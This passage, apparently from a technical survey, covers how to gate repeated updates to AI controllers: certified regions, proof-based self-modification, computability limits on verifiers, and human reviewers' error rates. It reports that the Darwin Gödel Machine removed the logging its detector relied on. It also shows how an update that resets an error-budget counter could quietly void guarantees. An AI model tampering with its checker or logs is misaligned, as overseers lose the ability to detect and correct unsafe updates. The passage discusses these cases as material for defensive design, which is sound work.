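Scrivens's Proposition 4 strictly separates classifiers from verifiers. Under overlap, a classifier that accepts no unsafe updates accepts no safe ones either, while a verifier can accept some safe updates and no unsafe ones (a positive TPR with δ = 0). But overlap imposes the same limit on every gate with the same input, including the ball.

The ball verifier fits Scrivens's definition of a classification gate, which reduces the parameters to a few measurements and then applies a yes-or-no rule. Its only measurement is the distance from θ₀, and its rule is a cutoff at r. The gate accepts safe updates and no unsafe ones, so safe and unsafe updates do not overlap on this measurement. The classifiers in the experiments might have done better with this one number than they did with 13 others.

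The advantage therefore comes from the designer's knowledge of a measured margin and a valid L, which together identify a region with no unsafe controllers. Any gate can use that knowledge, whether we call it a verifier or a classifier. A classifier trained without it has to find the region from examples.

Scrivens anticipates the objection that a verifier with an estimated L is as uncertain as a classifier with a very small δ. Scrivens replies that overlap makes a classifier's errors mathematically unavoidable, whereas an error in L is an engineering problem that better estimates can solve. The claim about L is reasonable. A valid L would remove the risk for every update in the ball at once, and a wrong L is a single fault shared by all of them, like a faulty simulator. But the claim about classifiers assumes overlap for every classifier, and the ball itself is a counterexample.

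Scrivens also responds to the objection that the list of trips is limited, pointing out that a classifier is equally tied to the updates and trips it was trained on, and that its guarantee there is only probabilistic. That is a fair comparison with the classifiers in the experiments. However, a statistical test on newly drawn layouts also covers layouts the tester did not try, with a known chance of error, while the ball gives certainty only for the hundred trips on the list.

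Scrivens's experimental comparison is also uneven, because the classifiers had to judge updates about 30 times larger than those behind the ball's 500 safe acceptances. A gate that accepted every one of the small updates would have had the same record of 500 safe acceptances and no unsafe ones. The theory paper has the same problem when it compares a classifier's ceiling of 32.7 safe acceptances in 10,000 steps with the ball's 5,000. The ceiling assumes a separation of 1 between safe and unsafe updates, while the 5,000 assumes updates small enough for half of them to land in the ball.

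Scrivens lists two relevant exceptions to the impossibility result. No gate is necessary if the system is far from any violation and all permitted changes are safe, and a classifier may succeed if the designer first restricts updates to a verified region. The experiment with 500 small updates fits the first exception, and the ball fits the second. Scrivens acknowledges that the ball requires smaller updates and offers chaining as the remedy, which works only while some margin remains.

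### Certified boxes

A ball puts the same limit on every parameter, although some affect behaviour far more than others. Scrivens found that the estimated safe radius for the 240-parameter controller is 37 times larger when only its time constants change than when the whole network can change. A region that allows more change in the less sensitive parameters could therefore permit much larger updates.

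In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. To certify a box, they calculate a range that covers every output that networks in the box can produce for a given input. If a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product is between 1.8 and 2.2. That range becomes the input to the next layer, and so on to the output. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network once. The worst output in the final range is at least as bad as the worst that any network in the box could give.

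An optimisation program then enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the worst-case accuracy on an earlier task above a chosen minimum. After that, the network can learn a new task from any data with any training method. If an update would take a parameter outside the box, the method moves it to the nearest permitted value. The ball verifier rejects such an update, whereas the box lets the system keep the permitted part.

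A certified box also saves error budget. The tester calculates the worst result in the box for each of N new test cases and averages them. For accuracy, with a permitted error probability of β, the correction for chance is

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 cases and β = 5%, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. If the tester fixed the box before drawing the cases, the corrected figure holds for every network in the box at once. The training program can then make a million updates inside the box without another test, whereas a gate that tests each candidate uses up part of its budget on every one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes during the optimisation, because the largest is often not the most useful. For ten boxes to be valid at the same time, the correction rises to 1.6 points.

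This method can restrict updates more than necessary because its range calculation ignores that two quantities may depend on the same number. If a hidden value h is between 1.8 and 2.2, then h − h is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. These overestimates grow from layer to layer, so in a deep network the early layers may have almost no room to change. In their experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the models and certified only a single added layer that classified their output.

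Keeping parameters inside a box can take away much of even a small network's ability to learn. In one test, a three-layer network learned to recognise two handwritten digits, then had to learn two more inside its box, and its average accuracy on the new pair was only 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the parameters, using some examples of the new digits to choose which ones to leave free. Choosing them this way requires knowing in advance roughly what the system will have to learn.

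Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to calculate the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training. An older method, InterContiNet, which starts with a large box and shrinks it until it meets the accuracy limit, took 70 seconds.

After each task, the method keeps only the parameters that lie in the boxes of all the tasks so far, so the permitted region can only shrink and may eventually be empty. If the tester has kept examples from the earlier tasks, the method can instead calculate a new box around the current parameters. Recalculating the box is the same idea as chaining, and it improved accuracy considerably in the hardest digit test.

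These boxes preserve average accuracy, so a certified network can still make a rare and dangerous mistake. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to policies learned by trial and error, with a labelling function that marks what is unsafe. It certifies a region around a safe policy and clips each parameter to bring updates back into that region. The guarantee covers the task for which the designer calculated the region. A robot trained this way in a second room would remain safe in the first, but the certificate would not cover collisions in the second.

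## What proofs cannot settle, and why the checker must stay fixed

The ball and the box each certify a small region around one controller. Schmidhuber's much more ambitious Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is useful.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) divides the machine's initial software into two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a program that would rewrite the software, together with a proof that running this program now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the program.

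The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and the environment. The environment axioms can allow for many possible environments, so a proof may be about average success across them. A proved rewrite is also better than continuing to search, even counting the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false, and the machine may then prove that a dangerous rewrite is useful.

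Some proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's examples include an environment that rewards the machine whenever it presses a lever, and a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. In each case, one short argument covers every situation. Changes to a neural network's parameters rarely allow such an argument. The old and new controllers do the same arithmetic with slightly different numbers, and which makes shorter trips depends on the room. A proof would have to cover how both controllers behave in every room the axioms allow. For a language model, the axioms would also have to describe the text that people write.

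Finding a proof can take far too long even if a short one exists. The searcher tries proof-generating programs and gives each a share of time that depends on its length. If a suitable program has 30 instructions, each chosen from a list of 20, the search can take about 20³⁰, or 10³⁹, times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that the search time has the best possible order of growth, but order of growth doesn't include constant factors like this one. A real machine would therefore miss many useful changes. This is a good reason to use statistical certificates like those of Wu and colleagues.

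### What Rice's theorem rules out

Other limits would remain even with unlimited computing time. Henry Rice proved the best known of them in 1953, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies it to AI safety. Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for all possible inputs, including whether it stops. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm that checks for the property can finish and answer correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

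Suppose a checker could always tell whether the robot's control program will ever cause a collision. Take any program M, and write a control program that keeps the robot still while it runs M, then drives into a wall if M stops. This control program is safe only if M runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

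The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and never approves an unsafe one or rejects a safe one. It allows sound checkers that reject some safe programs, as the ball verifier does. A checker can also take only certain kinds of programs as input, such as the robot's controller, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each time step and then stops. An engineer can check the controller on 100 trips of fixed length by running it. Schmidhuber similarly considers the theorem's infinite domains irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

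### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument directly to gates. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the incumbent p and a candidate q, and must always reach a decision. It is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than the incumbent, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

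Suppose a gate is both sound and complete, and let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0. Now write a candidate that runs the gate on the incumbent and itself, then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- if the gate accepts q, q outputs 0
- if the gate rejects q, q outputs 1

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete.

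Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs a candidate that defeats the gate. They extend the result to a program that only has to pick one improvement from a list, even if the program can read the code that generates the list. The list contains one candidate that outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other entry is a copy of the incumbent. The program therefore either picks a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or misses the only improvement.

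Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, a second gate can work through all possible sequences of flips and take the majority decision. The second gate would always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a training program can learn about the gate from its decisions.

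This result is a limited safety concern. A gate that rejects the candidate loses one improvement but installs nothing harmful. The candidate also has to run the gate, and a controller with 240 parameters cannot simulate the thousand test drives that its gate might use. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is better able to do this.

A gate can stay sound by accepting only updates that come with a proof it can check. According to Moser and colleagues, such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. With their score, however, it must miss improvements only because some incumbents never stop, and no sound set of axioms can prove this for every such incumbent. If the incumbent has stopped and output 0, a record of the candidate stopping and outputting 1 proves an improvement, so the gate need not miss any improvements over that incumbent. It is harder to prove that a candidate will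 never cause a collision, however long it runs. For arbitrary programs, any sound set of axioms leaves infinitely many safe candidates without a proof.

### What a time limit changes

The problem disappears if the score counts only what a program does within T steps, where T is fixed. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can then run each candidate for T steps and accept the first one that scores higher than the incumbent. If the number of candidates and the time for generating each one are also limited, this procedure always finishes. It accepts only candidates that improve the limited score, and it always finds an improvement if the list contains one. The candidate that runs the gate and does the opposite now scores 0, because running the gate takes more than T steps.

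The result extends to systems that interact with an environment if the possible actions and observations are finite, the environment's probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and both the number of steps and the computation per step are limited. The procedure may still be impractical, because with two possible sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, the gate might have to check 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, histories. In practice, a tester has to sample some of them and accept a chance of error.

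The time limit can also hide a decline. Suppose a system can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it solve one task within the limit and lose the ability to solve another. After five updates, its measured score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve falls from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

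### Claims that safety can never be verified

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI while making no errors, recognizing every safe system and using a practical amount of computation. The argument assumes that the system can run any program and that the verifier must handle all such systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although this may take too much computation. For finite systems, the argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which concerns statements about all finite structures at once. A gate only has to judge the candidates it receives, and it may reject any of them, including safe ones.

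Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can predict whether a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. But a gate doesn't need this prediction, because it can inspect the finished candidate and keep the incumbent if it finds no proof. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that persistent certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not apply once the designer restricts the updates, because a network inside a certified box can keep changing its behaviour while its guarantee holds. Gumbau Mezquita does discuss such restrictions, but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. That is reasonable, and many designers would accept the sacrifice.

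The paper also rejects having one AI supervise another, because it holds that an adequate supervisor would itself have to be a general AI. That may be true of a supervisor that must judge any system without help. But the ball verifier only calculates a distance, and a proof checker only checks each step of a proof.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues instead from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a safety policy as one string, x. He then shows that no fixed, sound proof system can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and its complexity is above n" once n is large enough.

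Suppose the system could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so it would be much shorter than n. That contradicts the proved statement that no program this short can print x.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. The conclusion does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only that x complies, not that x is complex. Suppose the policy limits the robot's speed to one metre per second, and the input contains a million random bits from its sensors. The verifier can certify every compliant case by comparing the chosen speed with the limit, even though it cannot prove that the bits have high complexity.

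Hasan instead recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case. But if the proof system had no proof for a case, nobody could attach one.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) makes the narrower claim that a system's verification of its own meaning and behaviour is NP-complete even in simplified forms. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly. But when the answer is yes, there is always a certificate that a computer can check quickly. If "yes" means "safe", the hard part is finding the certificate, which the training program can do before it submits the update.

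### Why a system cannot fully trust its own proofs

A different limit applies when a system tries to replace its checker. In their 2013 draft on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this limit the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that any action T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement of the form "this action is safe", it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

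The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". If we add "S is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged set can prove that T does not prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged set is therefore inconsistent. Since "S is false" contradicts T, T proves S.

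One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms, which its predecessor's axioms can prove reliable. But a system that starts with ten levels of such axioms runs out after ten generations. Another proposal in the tiling work uses an unspecified whole number for the remaining levels of trust and lowers it by one for each successor, so that every generation can use the same axioms.

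Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose actions by expected utility and ask when such an agent would want to modify itself. In their simplest case, the agent starts by choosing a plan that covers every possible observation. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, a plan that includes self-modification can never be better than one that produces the same behaviour without it.

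This result involves almost no trust in a successor, because the agent makes all its decisions at once. For an agent that decides one action at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that its decisions fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good, and they look for weaker ones. They present their results as mathematical sketches. Even a complete theory of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change itself, so a training program could still change it by accident.

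### Keeping the checker outside the updates

The Löbian obstacle matters when an update would replace the gate. It doesn't arise when the gate accepts new parameters for the robot, because the robot's network steers by arithmetic and doesn't prove that its actions are safe. The gate can therefore test the network or prove something about it directly.

A Gödel machine's rewrites can change its proof searcher too. Schmidhuber argues that any proof in favour of a rewrite automatically covers all the later changes that the rewrite affects. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the old one may therefore have to prove that any later change proved useful from those axioms really is useful. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of this.

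It is simpler to let the system change its parameters but not its checker. Besides the program that accepts or rejects updates, the checker includes the score, the test cases and how the tester draws them, the simulator, any margin or Lipschitz constant, and the record of how much of the error budget remains. When the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit part of its own checker, it removed the logging that its detector relied on.

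A small change to the records can undo a guarantee while every individual test remains valid. Suppose the error shares are again 0.05/[k(k + 1)], with a total budget of 5%, and an update resets the attempt counter k to 1 after every ten attempts. Each group of ten then uses about 4.5%, and after 200 attempts the shares add up to 91%. Similarly, if an update removes narrow gaps from the test layouts, later tests are still statistically correct but no longer measure safety in the room where the robot works.

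People will sometimes need to change the checker, and the evidence they need depends on the change. If a new version only runs faster, they can try to prove that it makes the same decision as the old one on every input. If they add a second check and accept an update only when both checks accept it, the false acceptance rate cannot rise, although the gate may reject more safe updates. If a change lets the gate accept updates it used to reject, they need new evidence about the gate itself, such as how often it accepts new unsafe updates, and a better driving score for the robot does not provide that.

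Software can protect the checker only if the system cannot alter that software. Young proposes physically enforced safety limits that do not depend on the state of the software. A mechanical speed limiter on the robot would keep working whatever parameters the gate accepted, but it could not keep the robot away from a table leg.

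## What this means for people who approve updates again and again

A person who approves or rejects updates is also a gate, with the same two error rates. Suppose an engineer reads a one-page report on each candidate update's test drives and decides whether to install the update. If the engineer approves 5% of unsafe updates and 90% of safe ones, δ is 5% and the TPR is 90%. With 1,000 proposals a year, 20 of them unsafe, the engineer will approve on average one unsafe update and 882 safe ones.

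The comparison is close as long as every decision depends on the same kind of report. The engineer then cannot do better than the best possible test on those reports, and the ceiling on safe acceptances applies to the engineer too. Scrivens considers red-team evaluations the closest practical counterpart to the gates in the theorems because they label outputs or updates as safe or unsafe. In these evaluations, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

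### What people can do that a fixed test cannot

An engineer who is unsure about a candidate can ask for another 1,000 test drives. The decision then depends on better evidence, as in a statistical test with a growing sample, so the ceiling for the one-page report no longer applies.

The engineer can also investigate why candidates fail. If three rejected candidates all hit the same table leg, the training score may reward short trips without penalising near misses. Correcting the score makes unsafe proposals rarer, which a gate cannot do by accepting and rejecting candidates.

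People can also stop the training program, which limits the number of proposals, and they can reinstall the old controller after a bad decision. The dual conditions don't account for this, so every unsafe acceptance counts equally, whether the robot runs the faulty controller for an hour or a year.

None of this helps if the engineer approves the four-hundredth routine update of the year without asking for anything. People can also be worse than the model, because a person's δ can rise as unsafe updates become rarer, while a fixed test's δ stays the same.

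### People miss more when unsafe cases are rare

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

A reviewer of updates who behaved the same way would approve 350 unsafe updates out of 10,000 proposals if 50% of the proposals were unsafe, and 30 if 1% were. Making unsafe proposals rarer is still worthwhile, but making them fifty times rarer would reduce unsafe approvals only about twelvefold.

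The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They added these slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

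| | Hospital, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (equivalent to δ) | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases cleared (equivalent to TPR) | 80% | 73% |

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the hospital, where the patients seemed real. Their argument is plausible, but it does not rule out the effect of other differences, such as interruptions.

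Researchers usually explain the effect as a shift in the cutoff. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The cutoff shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while people's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than the average reported, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

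The hospital figures don't fit a pure shift very well. Under the bell-curve formula, a shift that raised the share of healthy cases cleared from 73% to 80% would raise missed cancers from 12% to only about 17%. The remaining difference could be chance, since the hospital figure comes from 50 cancers, or the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than reminders to be strict.

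The shift also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every decision whether they were correct. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count milder cases as members of the rare category. People who approve updates seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the shift for them.

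A reviewer may also miss a rare kind of danger much more often than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a computer game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, but found items that appeared more than 1% of the time 92% of the time. If 2% of a robot's updates are unsafe but only one in 1,000 disables a safeguard, an engineer who has rejected many updates for causing collisions may still have little practice at spotting a disabled safeguard.

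All these tasks involve looking at pictures, often for a few seconds. An engineer can spend a day on one update and run new tests, so the percentages do not apply to reviewing updates. The direction of the effect probably does apply when the review is short and repetitive.

### Planting unsafe updates among the real ones

One remedy is to add known unsafe updates to the reviewer's work so that they are less rare, but similar methods have had mixed results in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that spreading known targets through the task, with feedback after each, reduced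 misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

Planted updates are more clearly useful for measuring δ. If an engineer approves 5 of 100 planted unsafe updates, the 95% confidence interval for δ runs from about 1.6% to 11%. That range is wide, but using it is better than assuming that the engineer catches everything. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar use for their planted mammograms. The planted updates have to resemble the unsafe updates that the training program produces, and the software must stop anyone from installing a planted update that the engineer approves.

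### Two reviewers who both have to approve

Suppose two engineers review each update and the system installs it only if both approve. Each approves 5% of unsafe updates and 90% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the unsafe updates and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the safe ones. If they always make the same mistakes, the pair approves 5% and 90%, the same as one engineer alone. Over 1,000 unsafe proposals, the pair would approve 2.5 on average in the first case and 50 in the second.

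Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between missing problems at random and missing the same ones every time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, developed a way to measure this. They showed each person the same displays twice and counted how often the person missed the same target both times. If misses are random, the rate of double misses is the product of the two miss rates. If the person always misses some targets, the rate is higher, up to the smaller of the two miss rates.

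When people looked for a clear white T among Ls on a plain background, their misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, some misses were still random, but people tended to miss the same faint letters again. A second look therefore helps more with targets that are easy to see than with difficult ones.

The same reasoning applies to two reviewers. Let d be the share of unsafe updates that nobody could recognise from the report, and s the chance that a reviewer misses one of the others. Then

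one reviewer's δ = d + (1 − d)·s

δ for two reviewers = d + (1 − d)·s²

If d is 2% and each engineer's δ is 5%, s is about 3.1% and the pair's δ is about 2.1%, or 21 unsafe approvals in 1,000. A third engineer with the same report would only reduce this to 20, because those 20 updates look safe to everyone. To catch them, someone needs different information, such as recordings of the closest passes or results from another simulator.

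Another reason to give reviewers different information is that, as Scrivens points out, a group of classifiers that accepts only when all its members agree is itself a single classifier, so the same limits apply. Suppose an engineer approves 5% of unsafe updates and 90% of safe ones, which is a separation of 2.9 if the evidence follows bell curves. If the engineer already makes the best possible use of the report, no group reading the same report can approve more than 55% of safe updates while keeping δ, the share of unsafe updates approved, at 0.25%. The pair can reach 81% only if the second engineer brings new information or the first missed something in the report.

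In the hospital study, six radiologists in the laboratory read every case, including 15 cancers that their colleagues had missed in the clinic. All six found 7 of the 15, and at least one found each of the other 8. Most of the missed cancers were therefore detectable, which suggests a second reader could help, but the evidence is weaker because the second readings took place under different conditions.

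### When the reviewer sees a machine's opinion first

A person who approves updates often starts from an automated gate's result, and so may repeat its errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or an AI system. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

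The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those (62%). When the first reader had found the cancer, the second missed it only 4% of the time. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about 6 double misses instead of 32. The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from second readers copying the first, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect and every second reader saw the first opinion.

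The radiologists deferred to the AI no more than to their colleagues. Their odds of reaching the correct decision, adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, were about twice as high when the AI had gone first, mainly because they removed many of its false alarms. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly and none that a colleague had. They found 85% of cancers when the AI went first and 91% when a radiologist did.

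The dangerous case is an unsafe update that the automated gate has passed. A company that multiplies the gate's δ by the engineer's δ will underestimate the risk if the engineer sees the gate's result before deciding. The engineer could instead record a decision before seeing it. Comparing the two decisions on deliberately planted unsafe updates would also show how often the gate and the engineer miss the same ones.

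### Where to spend the effort

The next table compares several arrangements for the engineer's 1,000 proposals, 20 of them unsafe. For batches, it assumes the engineer approves 5% of unsafe batches and 90% of safe ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe approvals per year | Safe updates approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 882 |
| Two reviewers, always the same errors | 1 | 882 |
| Two reviewers, 2% of unsafe updates look safe to both | 0.42 | 794 |
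| Two reviewers, independent errors | 0.05 | 794 |
| One reviewer with twice as much evidence | 0.04 | 882 |
| One reviewer, batches of 20 updates | 0.83 batches | about 600 |

Doubling the evidence raises the separation from 2.9 to 4.1 if the new evidence is independent of the old and equally informative, and both follow bell curves. One engineer can then approve 90% of safe updates with a δ of about 0.2%, slightly better than two independent reviewers on both counts. Two separate votes lose information because an approval counts the same whether the engineer was certain or almost rejected the update. New test drives in the same simulator repeat its faults, so the gain will be smaller unless the new evidence comes from another source.

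Batches do badly in the table because it leaves out their main advantage: the engineer can spend 20 times as long on each review. A third of the batches would contain an unsafe update, so the engineer would also encounter unsafe updates regularly. The visual search results suggest that this might make the engineer less likely to miss them, although nobody in those studies reviewed batches of updates.

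Staged release limits the damage from a wrong approval. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each make 100 trips a day, and an approved controller collides once in 1,000 trips. Installing it on every robot would cause about 100 collisions on the first day. If ten robots run it for a week first, they make 7,000 trips, and the chance of no collision is about 0.1%. The company will almost certainly find the fault after one or two collisions.

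The same week is nearly useless against a rarer fault. A controller that collides once in 100,000 trips has a 93% chance of getting through it without a collision, and then causes about one collision a day across all the robots. From that point, the damage depends on how quickly the company finds the cause and restores the old controller. If an unsafe update causes h collisions a day and stays installed for T days, the expected total is

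(expected number of unsafe approvals) · h · T

If the engineer approves one unsafe update a year and it causes one collision a day, there will be 30 collisions a year if detection takes 30 days and one if it takes a day. Cutting detection time from 30 days to one prevents as many collisions as cutting the engineer's δ from 5% to 0.17%, and is probably much easier.

Rollback cannot undo an injury. It also takes more work the longer the company waits, because by the thirtieth day the company will have installed about 70 further updates on top of the faulty one. Restoring the old controller removes them all, and the company has to retest any it wants to keep. Some faulty updates also give no warning. If an update removes a spare safeguard, the robot may run normally for months until the other safeguard fails.

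### Approving a plan for future updates

Regulators of medical software have reduced the number of reviews by approving some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical devices that use AI. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can install the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require an application. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan has to describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. The FDA document is a set of recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that its guidance creates no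 legally enforceable duties.

Under such a plan, the regulator reviews the gate, and the gate accepts or rejects each update. This avoids the fatigue of repeated approvals and lets experts spend much longer on one decision. But a mistake in the plan affects every update made under it, like the faulty simulator described at the beginning.

A plan with these parts doesn't necessarily include an error budget. If each update only has to pass a test with a 5% error probability, the risk adds up over the years. The manufacturer could instead set one total error probability for all the tests and, to prevent bio-creep, compare every candidate with earlier approved versions. The plan is a good place for these rules because the manufacturer has to write down its methods before it sees the candidates.

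AI developers and researchers have discussed a different document, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each update changes the system, so someone has to check whether the argument still holds. The more updates there are, the greater the chance that the argument for at least one of them is wrong. A safety case for the whole series would have to limit that chance, or show that the arguments for the individual updates share their weak points and so are likely to be right or wrong together.

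Companies also publish general rules for managing risk. In May 2026, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. To turn rules like these into an error budget, a company would also need to count its approvals, estimate how often its reviewers approve something unsafe, and limit the total risk across all approvals.

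Estimating δ is the hardest part. If a company wants at most a 5% chance of an unsafe approval in 50 decisions, it can allow each decision a δ of 0.1%. By the rule of three, its reviewers would have to reject 3,000 planted unsafe updates without a mistake to establish that rate. At one hour each, this would take one person about a year and a half, and the result would be out of date if the updates had changed by then. Automated tests can cover that many fresh cases for the dangers they measure. The engineers' time is better spent finding dangers that the tests leave out and deciding when to stop.
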